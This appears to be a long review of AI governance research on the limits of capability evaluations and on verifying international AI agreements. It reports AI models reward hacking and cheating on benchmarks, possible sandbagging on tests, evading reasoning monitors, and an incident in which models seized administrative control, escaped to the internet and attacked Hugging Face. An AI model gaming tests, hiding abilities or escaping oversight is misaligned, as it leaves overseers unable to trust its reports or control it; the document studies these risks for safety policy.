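Barnett and Thiergart write that they "do not have an adequate answer" to what companies should do instead, but they give five preliminary recommendations. Independent auditors should get the same access to models as the developers have, test first, and return to check the developers' tests. Companies should set conservative red lines and halt development when a test crosses one, at least until they can make a more principled case for safety. Companies should also invest much more in cybersecurity, to protect against insiders and models that might copy themselves out, and monitor continuously for signs of misalignment. Finally, someone should fund research that could lead to a replacement for safety methods based mainly on capability tests.

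These recommendations are consistent with the claim that the limits "cannot be overcome within the current paradigm", by which the authors mean measuring abilities from observed behaviour. The recommended research aims to move beyond that paradigm. Security and monitoring reduce the harm when a test has missed something, and audits make a miss less likely, though the authors say audits do not fix the underlying problem. None of these measures sets an upper bound on a model's abilities.

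The red lines are harder to defend. Barnett and Thiergart want them to be conservative because a model may be able to do more than a test reveals. But the margin needed depends on how much the test missed, which they say nobody can know. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, a company would have needed to stop at a twentieth of the level it feared. Barnett and Thiergart admit that what counts as "conservative enough" may be uncertain, and they emphasize keeping to a line once a company has drawn it. They expected pressure to get around a bad result, either with a quick fix or by arguing that the science of testing was too young to justify a halt.

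### Cheating and the lower bound

Two years later, the team's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) surveyed the evidence on models that score well in ways the task-setter did not intend. This happens because developers train models on measurable substitutes for what they want, such as whether a program passes its tests, and training reinforces whatever raises the score.

Some of the cases are hard to reconcile with the December paper's most optimistic claim, that a success "conclusively establishes" an ability. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a software-repair benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successes the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Only the other 37% are clear evidence of the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems,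 found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on a set of software tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. METR did not treat the resulting scores as a robust measure of the model's abilities.

So a score can overstate or understate a model's ability. An evaluation can still set a lower bound on what the model can do, since the model can do whatever it did during the test. But someone has to read through its actions to find out what that was, and any cheating may reveal a more worrying skill than the one being tested. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 twice worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found the answers online and decoded them. It tried and failed in sixteen other runs.

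Rogero also describes the most serious incident of the year. For more than two months, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system during training, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company patched the holes and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it closely fits Barnett and Thiergart's earlier warning that training and internal use could be dangerous before any release.

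Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they do, apart from GPT models, and ImpossibleBench found the same, except for Claude, but SpecBench found the opposite. More capable models do cheat in more elaborate ways. Developers can reduce cheating by making tests harder to exploit, or by telling a model during training that exploits are allowed, so that it does not learn to associate them with disobedience. Monitoring a model's written reasoning also helps, although a model may learn to hide its intentions if developers penalise what the monitor finds. Rogero found no fix that holds up as models quickly become more capable, and recommended no policy.

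### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is close to a trial of what *Declare and Justify* proposes. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic breaks its case for low risk into numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Barnett and Thiergart had raised all these possibilities in 2024.

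Anthropic is also concerned that a model could sandbag, or hold back on a test, to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). OpenAI's finding that its latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than its predecessor did adds to this concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

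*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's opinion of Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right as of July, mainly because METR thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR thought the report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

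This supports Barnett and Thiergart on most points, but it raises a difficulty for their claim in the December paper that evaluations cannot establish what a model is unable to do, because METR's reassurance depends on such a judgement. METR offered a best guess rather than a proof, so it does not contradict the paper outright. But the guess seems reasonable, and it shows that the paper's claim is too strong as worded. When a model fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous one, despite serious efforts to make it succeed, that is good evidence of a limit. The evidence weakens as models get closer to the dangerous level, which is when a developer most needs it.

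The review also shows how strict *Declare and Justify* would be in practice. METR's reviewers judged the risk and the justification separately, and considered the risk low but the justification inadequate. Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, reviewers who find a justification inadequate should stop development, even if they expect no harm.

Evidence on automated AI research suggests that the margin is shrinking. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model had reached the top of the available autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In November, METR again found low catastrophic risk, this time from the July models, but thought it plausible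 that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Forecasting also fell short in one case. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Barnett and Thiergart said forecasters needed a track record, and this is a poor start to one, though a single miss does not prove that forecasting is hopeless.

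### The case for deciding on imperfect evidence

People who want to use evaluations in decisions to proceed can reply that no one needs an upper bound. A decision needs a probability, and a failed test can change one. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that their tests would miss the ability, if it were there, with probability $\beta$. Assume also that a model without the ability always fails. After a failed test, the chance that the model is dangerous is

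$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{0.2\,\beta}{0.2\,\beta + 0.8}$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, the chance falls from 20% to about 7%. Further independent tests would lower it again, and so would other evidence, such as records of how staff and customers use the model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a broadly similar approach. Like Barnett and Thiergart, it calls for companies to substantiate their inferences from measurements and to face independent assessment where the stakes are high. But it would have the assessor weigh the evidence against how severe and reversible an error would be and what the alternatives are, and it does not always require ruling out every rival explanation before anyone acts.

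Better access can also improve the evidence. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that broad access to companies let it state a bound on risk without the caveats that its earlier projects needed. For assessing misalignment, it considers periodic reviews of a whole company much more promising than testing each model at release. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors in November. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors may receive training checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, although he thinks this is less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The arrangement resembles the audits that the December paper recommends.

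The strength of the reply depends on $\beta$, the chance that a test misses a real danger. For misuse by amateurs, a developer can estimate $\beta$ by hiring skilled attackers and seeing what they find that the standard tests missed. But if a model recognises tests and holds back, and has a 95% chance of escaping detection, the same test finding nothing lowers the estimated probability of danger only from 20% to about 19%. More tests of the same kind add little because the model can hold back on all of them. Developers cannot measure $\beta$ directly in this case unless they already know how to detect that the model is holding back.

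Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone concentrates on auditing. Vague wording is also a problem for *Declare and Justify*, since reviewers can do little with a list of assumptions that aren't stated precisely. Publication does not always let outsiders check the findings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the main points.

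Evaluations can therefore support a decision to proceed when the worst outcome is limited or the model is far from dangerous. MIRI's leaders think neither condition holds for superintelligence. A 7% chance of a serious but recoverable accident might be worth taking for a useful product, but almost nobody would accept the same chance of extinction. Someone who thinks the starting probability of extinction is tiny, or that stopping would mean giving up a great deal, could agree with all the claims about measurement in the two papers and still choose to continue.

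### An argument for stopping, addressed to regulators

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart want AI development to stop when a developer cannot justify its assumptions. They present the proposal as a practical way to make development more transparent, but this rule is much more drastic than that suggests. They also say that many of the assumptions "cannot currently be well justified". They do not state the consequence, but a regulator who agreed and applied the rule strictly would have to stop frontier developers that rest their safety case on evaluations, until someone found a better way to show safety.

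The rule would still be narrower than MIRI's halt. Neither paper proposes an international agreement or a way to verify compliance with one, though the team was studying verification at the same time. One country could adopt the rule while its rivals continued developing AI. A developer could also, in principle, satisfy the rule with a new kind of safety argument. MIRI's leaders would similarly allow development to resume once people know how to do it safely.

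The papers do more to show that evaluations cannot replace a halt than to improve the existing approach. They hedge somewhat by proposing audits and security measures that would be useful without a halt, but they present these only as partial measures. There is no sign that Barnett and Thiergart considered the danger smaller than MIRI's leaders did. Their argument rules out the most respectable alternative to a halt, which is to keep building and rely on tests to show when to stop.

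They do think evaluations can help bring about a halt, and they hoped that clear signs of misalignment would help create a consensus. A worrying result can give governments and companies a shared reference point and build support for restrictions. Something similar happened in 2026. Cotra writes that after that year's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to work on safety, and a number of researchers and industry leaders came to favour a slower pace. Formal red lines held up less well. Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance of safety. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The companies slowed down in response to their models' visible behaviour, and could still decide how long the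 slowdown would last.

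## The first study of how to verify AI agreements

A government that wanted AI development halted for longer than the companies chose would need a way to verify the halt, both at home and in rival countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart 2024) surveys ways to do this. The TGT published it on November 27, 2024, and it has been on the preprint site arXiv since June 2025. It was the team's first study of verification, though other researchers had already proposed many of the methods and Barnett had co-written a paper on the subject earlier in 2024. Thiergart led the research, and Scher did most of the analysis and writing.

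Scher and Thiergart imagined the United States and China checking each other's compliance with a treaty. A government that cheated would have physical control of its chips and billions of dollars to spend on hiding a forbidden project. A measure that made training 20% more expensive might deter a company, but such a government could easily afford it. They therefore wanted measures that would make a forbidden training run take at least a hundred times as long, although they thought weaker measures could help in combination.

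### Three goals and a stand-in

The report covers in detail three possible goals for inspectors: finding out where the world's AI chips are, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of a model evaluation are authentic.

Scher and Thiergart chose these goals to illustrate the available methods, not to recommend them for a treaty. An ideal agreement, they wrote, might allow development only after an international body had approved a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But nobody understood AI safety well enough to say what a sound safety case would contain, so inspectors would have had little to check. Scher and Thiergart used a threshold for training computation as a stand-in, because American and European rules already referred to training computation and inspectors can at least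 try to add it up.

They did not expect the stand-in to work for long. Besides the problem of better algorithms, danger could come from training an existing model further or just from running it. And some large training runs might turn out to be safe.

Work on thresholds would still be useful if governments later agreed on safety cases. They would need to know that a developer had followed its safety case and that nobody was training a frontier model without one. An appendix to the report sketches such a regime, which relies on the methods for detecting large training runs to rule out unapproved projects.

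To authenticate an evaluation, the two sides could use a Trusted Execution Environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code they have both approved. During the test, it computes a short fingerprint of the model's weights and code, which an inspector can compare with the fingerprint of the model in use. This would expose a developer that tested a safer model than the one it deployed. Scher and Thiergart considered the problem mostly solved in principle but doubted that existing chips could keep their secret keys from a determined state. They expected a secure version to take one to four years. Even an authentic result would have the limits Barnett and Thiergart described.

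### How much access each method needs

Scher and Thiergart rated the technical feasibility of each method. "High" means they knew of no major technological hurdle, and "medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably produce in a year. The times cover both design and installation.

| Method | What the monitored country has to allow | Feasibility | Time |
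|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Disclosure of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips in data centres | Visits by inspectors | High | Under 1 year |
| Remote location checks | Very little, once chips are secure | High | 2–4 years |
| Re-running declared work | Use of its code, data and weights in a trusted facility | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Power and network signatures | Sensors, plus a temporary look at code | High | Under 2 years |
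| Bandwidth limits | Visits and cameras, but no look at code | High | Under 2 years |
| Secure processors beside chips | Installation, then monitoring of the chips | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Inspectors reading code | Extensive access to AI projects | Medium | 1–2 years |
| Satellites, spies and financial intelligence | Nothing | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Contact with its staff | High | Under 1 year |

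These ratings assume that all governments are as committed as the United States was after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Scher and Thiergart called their assumptions very optimistic and had low confidence in most of the estimates, so the table is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting dates. It also shows their main practical conclusion, that access for inspectors can often replace technology. A country could join a verification regime fairly soon if it let inspectors come in and read code, but it would have to wait for better hardware if it wanted to keep its secrets.

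### Finding the chips

The low-tech way to locate chips is for each country to declare its AI data centres and the chips in them, and for inspectors to visit and check a random sample against the declaration. Cameras and guarded exits show whether anyone removes chips between visits. The START nuclear arms treaty included similar continuous monitoring.

This can detect a country moving chips it has declared, but not one hiding chips it never declared. Millions of AI chips already existed in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they were. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre and monitor the machines needed to build another factory.

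Looking for secret data centres instead would be much less reliable. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. From a satellite, an AI data centre may look like any other data centre, or even like another industrial building. A state could also use distributed training to make twenty such clusters work like one with 100,000 chips, and would probably accept a 30% increase in cost to do so.

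Remote location checks would spare countries most of the visits. Servers at known places send a signal to the chip and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes time $t$ puts the chip within a distance

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip can delay its answer to seem farther away, but it can't seem closer. The weak point is the private key with which the chip signs its reply. Anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer from the expected place while the real chip works elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart thought existing chips were probably not secure enough against a state.

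### Checking what the chips do

It is harder to establish what a chip is being used for, since training a model and running one both consist of basic arithmetic. The report's general answer is compute accounting. The operator shows that its chips have spent so much time on permitted work that too little is left for a violation:

$$H_{\text{total}} - H_{\text{verified}} < H_{\text{violation}}$$

In 90 days, 10,000 H100-class chips can perform about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If an agreement forbids training runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the operator can leave almost a third of that computation unexplained. If the limit is $10^{24}$ FLOP, the operator can leave only about 3% unexplained. The allowance is even smaller if the country has other data centres, because the country could combine the unexplained computation from all of them.

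A verifier could check an operator's declared work by repeating part of it. The operator would keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The verifier picks a few segments at random, repeats the training in each from one saved copy, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. This exposes invented workloads using a fraction of the original computation. A cheating operator might declare one forbidden run as several smaller ones, each continuing from where the last stopped. The verifier could perhaps prevent this by requiring every run to start from provably random weights.

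Repeated calculations create another gap in verification. Chips often redo calculations during training to save memory, so a run that theoretically needs $10^{25}$ FLOP may use $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. An operator could claim to have repeated calculations when it had used the time for something else. In this example, a third of the work could be hidden this way, far more than a strict limit would allow.

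Re-running is also among the most intrusive methods. The record contains the model, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Both sides would need a data centre that they trusted not to leak, and Scher and Thiergart thought building one might take up to six years.

Measuring power use or network traffic from outside would reveal less to inspectors. Training usually produces different patterns from inference (running a finished model), but a state could disguise training by making it somewhat slower. Scher and Thiergart suggested letting inspectors read the code briefly while they record the pattern of an approved task, then watch only for departures from that pattern. A cheating state would have to imitate that specific pattern, which is harder than resembling inference in general. But inspectors would need to read the code again whenever the permitted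 work changed in a major way.

### A limit on communication

The report's most detailed proposal is to restrict how fast groups of chips can communicate. Inspectors would divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Someone using a model sends and receives only text, while pods that train a model together have to exchange corrections to its weights.

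Scher and Thiergart estimated the difference from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each pod has to send about 810 gigabytes of corrections after every batch of training data, or roughly every 6.2 seconds:

$$\frac{810\ \text{GB}}{6.2\ \text{s}} \approx 131\ \text{GB/s}$$

A pod that runs the model for users needs at most about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less than training needs. A cheat could narrow the gap by compressing the corrections and exchanging them less often. Based on published methods, Scher and Thiergart allowed for a hundredfold reduction from each, which would cut what training needs to about 13 megabytes per second. They proposed a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which would still make training about a hundred times slower.

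Another hundredfold improvement in distributed training would eliminate that margin. Inspectors could then tighten the limit somewhat, because text compresses well, but only to a point. The limit would also block most image and video generation. Even loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that allows fast transfers every couple of days, and a camera pointed at it.

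A more basic weakness is that developers may come to spend most of their computation on generating material for a model to learn from, which is inference and therefore allowed under the limit. Scher and Thiergart mentioned this possibility in 2024 and accepted that some changes in training methods could make the limit useless. The limit was still probably their best option for an agreement needed soon, because it used existing technology and kept inspectors away from the code.

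For the longer term they favoured devices called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEGs. In the version they considered most practical, a small secure processor sits next to the AI chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor can compare the chip's memory with the declared work, limit the chip's connections to other chips, or shut the chip off when a licence expires. An international authority could update these rules remotely, so governments could install the devices before deciding what to forbid. FlexHEGs were at an early stage of development, and each side would have to trust that the other had not planted a flaw during design or manufacture.

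### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

Methods that rely on people can reveal almost any kind of violation, including a secret chip factory or a false entry in a registry. Intelligence agencies can look for unexplained purchases, unusual electricity use or researchers who have disappeared from public view. They can do this without the other country's consent, but they may miss a small site or fail to prove what it is for. Interviews in neutral places could reveal inconsistencies. A whistleblower programme would offer protection, such as asylum, and a way to report violations even under heavy surveillance.

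A government can evade all of these by giving the work to a few loyal people and watching them closely. This would have been difficult with the models of 2023 and 2024. A later study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding the Microsoft staff who also worked on it, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The researchers warned that the number could fall as AI systems take over engineering work, which would leave fewer people who could reveal what a government was doing.

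The most intrusive idea in this group is to keep track of the hundreds or thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart rated it highly feasible and ready within a year, but noted that it would infringe on privacy and national sovereignty. Their rating depends heavily on the assumption of strong political will, because a democracy would find it hard to monitor scientists who had broken no law.

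### The "Six Layers" study

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, reached similar conclusions in July 2025 after reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts. They describe six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. The two studies are not completely independent, because three of the RAND study's five authors had discussed or commented on the MIRI report, and Scher and Thiergart had cited the RAND study before it appeared.

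Both pairs of conclusions suggest that verification is achievable, but that most of the technical methods need years of development and those that rely on people would be available first. Baker and colleagues add that a regime that checks declared data centres perfectly but hidden ones badly is inadequate, because a violator needs to find only one gap. They wanted each layer of verification to be able to catch every kind of violation by itself, so that the others could serve as backup.

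Baker and colleagues were more pessimistic about security features inside chips. Individual researchers with small budgets had repeatedly broken leading companies' protections, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module. If the features turned out to be flawed, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices are easier to inspect and replace, which supports Scher and Thiergart's preference for putting the secure processor next to existing chips at first. Baker and colleagues also gave less weight to using outside measurements to distinguish training from inference. They treated this method as a supplement because it cannot show which model someone is training or whether the rules permit that training.

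The studies agree that violations get easier with time. Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, close to the figure in MIRI's letter to NTIA. Suppose a dangerous system now takes $C$ FLOP, inspectors can reliably detect secret runs down to $D$, and the requirement falls by a factor $g$ each year. The dangerous run becomes small enough to hide after

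$$T = \frac{\ln(C/D)}{\ln g}$$

years. If $C$ is a hundred times $D$ and $g$ is 3, this takes about four years. At the rate of 60 suggested in the December 2025 analysis on the team's blog, it takes a little over one. Both figures assume that research continues at the same pace under the agreement.

In response, Scher and Thiergart proposed monitoring more chips, in smaller clusters, as time passed. Baker and colleagues doubted that any regime could keep a fixed amount of computation or a particular ability out of reach forever. They saw verification mainly as a way to monitor the most advanced AI, so that people could understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. That plan is reasonable for better cyberattacks, but not for the kind of superintelligence that MIRI's leaders fear. If no defence would work, the agreement has to keep tightening its limits or slow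 the progress that makes cheating easier. Baker and colleagues mentioned slowing progress as a costly way to gain time, through rules on making and acquiring AI hardware and perhaps on large algorithmic experiments.

### One set of tools for several policies

Most of this catalogue would be useful under almost any agreement. Baker and colleagues listed rules that require safety tests, publication of results, shared access to models, limits on military AI, or a halt to work on a model whose risks are unmanageable. In each case a verifier has to know what models, data and code people used on large numbers of chips. Registries, inspections, re-running, secure processors, interviews and whistleblowers all help establish this. A bandwidth limit can enforce a high or low threshold.

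Authenticated evaluations matter more in a mild agreement, because countries that continue to develop AI have to keep testing new models. A complete shutdown would need the fewest verification tools, since inspectors could check that a data centre draws no power or that its chips have been removed from their racks. But MIRI wants people to keep using existing AI systems during a halt, so inspectors would still have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training.

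Almost everything in the catalogue could also serve agreements short of a halt, but a halt requires stricter use of the same tools. It needs lower limits, which leave less room for unexplained chip time, and it has to cover smaller clusters and last longer. A bandwidth limit that depends on network equipment suits a short agreement better than a permanent one, since a country that leaves the treaty can reconnect its chips. A long halt would probably also need restrictions on chip production and research, which the 2024 report covers only briefly. Those restrictions would also help preserve a milder cap for many years. The team compared the technical measures that various governance plans would need in a breakdown MIRI published in July 2025, and it studied how to verify research restrictions in 2026.

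### What the neutrality means

Scher and Thiergart did not argue for a halt, and they stated that the views in the report were theirs and not MIRI's. They also wrote that international cooperation might be unnecessary, at least for a while, if the United States kept its lead through export controls and good security, because the American government could then control frontier development through its own laws. Someone looking for disagreement with MIRI's leaders could point to both of these things.

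However, Scher and Thiergart listed a global pause among the "more ambitious and risk-reducing" goals and named its verification as a subject for future work. In one of their imagined futures, an escaped AI system causes hundreds of deaths, and the United States and China reconsider the race. In the story, "the ideal situation would be to stop entirely", but each country fears that the other will continue. Verification is supposed to reduce this mistrust. The two countries agree to limit new training runs, but Scher and Thiergart leave open whether this means slowing down or stopping completely.

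The neutrality therefore looks like an effort to help any negotiator, including one who wants a halt. It is weak evidence that the authors doubted whether a halt would be desirable. They assumed the political will from the start, so the report doesn't show whether they thought governments would ever agree to a halt.

Scher and Thiergart's recommendations for early work closely fit the idea of an off switch. They wanted governments to start tracking existing chips and the supply chain, secure model weights against theft, and develop FlexHEGs, trusted data centres and chips that can run models but not train them. All of this takes years, and they also thought that waiting could make the task impossible, because a superintelligent system would probably defeat any safeguard people could design today.

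## The 2025 research agenda and the decision to build an off switch first

Scher and Thiergart's verification report assumed political will. Six months later, in May 2025, the team turned to what governments could do without it. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is a research agenda of about 400 questions, organized around four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. It was also the team's fullest account of its strategy up to that point. Barnett and Scher want an international halt that might last for decades, but they write that one is "not currently politically tractable". They therefore ask governments to build the means of stopping first and decide later whether to use them.

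The request for an off switch was not new, since MIRI's leaders had named it as their fallback in January 2024. The agenda adds the reasoning behind it and a comparison with the alternatives. It also says it gives the team's views rather than those of MIRI as a whole, which makes it somewhat better evidence of what the researchers think.

### Four scenarios

Barnett and Scher favour a scenario in which countries build an off switch together and eventually use it to halt AI development. In the US national project scenario, the American government takes charge of AI development and races to superintelligence, hoping for an advantage too large for any other country to challenge. The light-touch scenario resembles the world of 2025, where companies make the main decisions with little interference. In the threat of sabotage scenario, the United States and China keep each other's AI weak by threatening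 to disrupt any project that goes too far.

The agenda rates each scenario for four kinds of catastrophe. "Lock-in" means that harmful values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
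| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are judgements not based on probabilities, and the comparison makes the halt look better than it should. The halt's low ratings assume that countries have agreed on it and are enforcing it, while the difficulty of achieving this appears only in a list of drawbacks. Someone deciding what to work on also needs to know how likely governments are to achieve it. The ratings also put a war that most people survive on the same scale as extinction. That matters less to Barnett and Scher, who consider loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon and rate only the halt as low on that risk.

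The case for a national project is that one government could impose the same safeguards on everybody and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei have described versions of such a project. But it would have to stay ahead of China, prevent theft, avoid war with countries that felt threatened, and align its system quickly. It would then have to use superintelligence to control other countries' AI, perhaps despite their nuclear weapons, while preventing anyone from using the system to seize power at home. Barnett and Scher think a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction whoever built it, so an American victory would be about as bad as a Chinese one.

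That conclusion depends on alignment being hard. If alignment is fairly easy, who wins matters a great deal, and the main objections left are war and the abuse of power. The agenda lists the difficulty of alignment among the assumptions that readers might reject and refers them to other work for the argument.

Light-touch government is the easiest option because it is the default. It delivers economic benefits quickly and gives China less cause for alarm. Some people think it would spread power more evenly, though Barnett and Scher are unsure. Their main objection is that nobody has explained how it ends safely. A company might gain the decisive advantage instead of a government, with much the same dangers. Better defensive technology might protect people from each other's AI, but it would have to work against every serious weapon, and biological weapons are probably easier to make than to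 stop. Or the United States and China might inspect each other's projects and advance slowly together.

Barnett and Scher reject slow joint progress, which is close to pacing, because nobody can reliably tell which AI systems are misaligned. They say this makes an agreement that forbids misaligned AI but lets capabilities grow "currently impossible". They therefore agree with MIRI's leaders about what would be sufficient, whatever they think governments will accept.

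### Deterrence by sabotage

The sabotage scenario resembles one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. Each would threaten the other's most dangerous projects with covert interference or cyberattacks and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

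Abecassis examined the idea in *Refining MAIM* (April 2025), an essay that MIRI published as the author's view alone. The essay lists seven conditions for deterrence. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing a red line. The side making the threat must be able to state that line clearly and see when the rival crosses it. It must also have the means and the will to carry out the threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival would gain by crossing the line, and the rival must respond to such incentives.

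MAIM is weakest on the red line. Hendrycks suggested drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help, a process he expected to take months and to be visible from outside. Abecassis replied that the process might go too fast to stop, and that this was about the latest point at which governments could react. Companies also hand research over to AI gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, is also difficult. A model trained to be better at programming probably gets better at AI research too, and even its developers cannot predict by how much. A foreign government would have to judge this through spies. It could threaten to attack unless it was allowed to carry out inspections, but without them it would not know when an attack was justified.

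The threat may also be too weak. Developers can go back to a saved copy of a model, so if an attack corrupts a training run, they lose only the work done since that copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis had never seen sabotage stop AI development in a tabletop exercise, though the sample was small. A developer that loses two weeks to each of six attacks in a year still gets more than three quarters of the year's work done. That delay would hardly deter a government that expects either to dominate the world or to be dominated. A harsher threat would have to include targets unrelated to AI, which would make a general war more likely.

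MIRI's essay does not object to force as such. It begins with Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb rogue data centres and ends by recommending deterrence with earlier red lines, drawn at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. Other countries can detect these more easily and can destroy them before anyone has a dangerous system. The drawback is that everyone gives up some benefits of advanced AI. A standoff with red lines that early would closely resemble a halt, enforced in large part by threats rather than by a treaty.

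Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They repeated the prediction that capable states would probably threaten a rival's project and argued for measures to stabilise the standoff. Their prediction could be right even if Abecassis is right that such threats wouldn't work.

Barnett and Scher were unsure whether such a standoff was likely or would last. In their account it holds only if countries can notice and stop a forbidden project before it succeeds:

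$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{breakout}}$$

Breakout time is how long a country needs to get from permitted activities to a dangerous capability. If spies take four months to notice a project and the response takes another two, a country that needs only five months will finish before others can stop it. Governments can make this less likely by letting in observers or by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Enough of these measures would turn the standoff into something like an off switch. Without them, even a peaceful standoff might leave countries free to build misaligned AI for commercial reasons.

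### Building the switch before agreeing to use it

Barnett and Scher think it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development, even while people disagree about whether it needs to. They expect support from people who worry mainly about terrorism or military instability, since tracking chips and securing models would help with those problems too. Work on the off switch also has to start early because much of the equipment and many of the institutions do not exist yet.

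Taken together, the agenda's questions imply that an off switch would need at least the following:

- a record of where AI chips are, and ways to monitor or shut down the data centres that hold them
- controls on chip production, so that no country can secretly replace what it has given up
- a definition of dangerous activity, which may have to cover further training and the running of finished models as well as large training runs
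- security for model weights and for algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make AI cheaper or more capable
- an authority entitled to order a stop, a clear chain of command, and protection against hackers, misaligned AI and officials who might abuse the power
- emergency plans for an AI system that has escaped its developers

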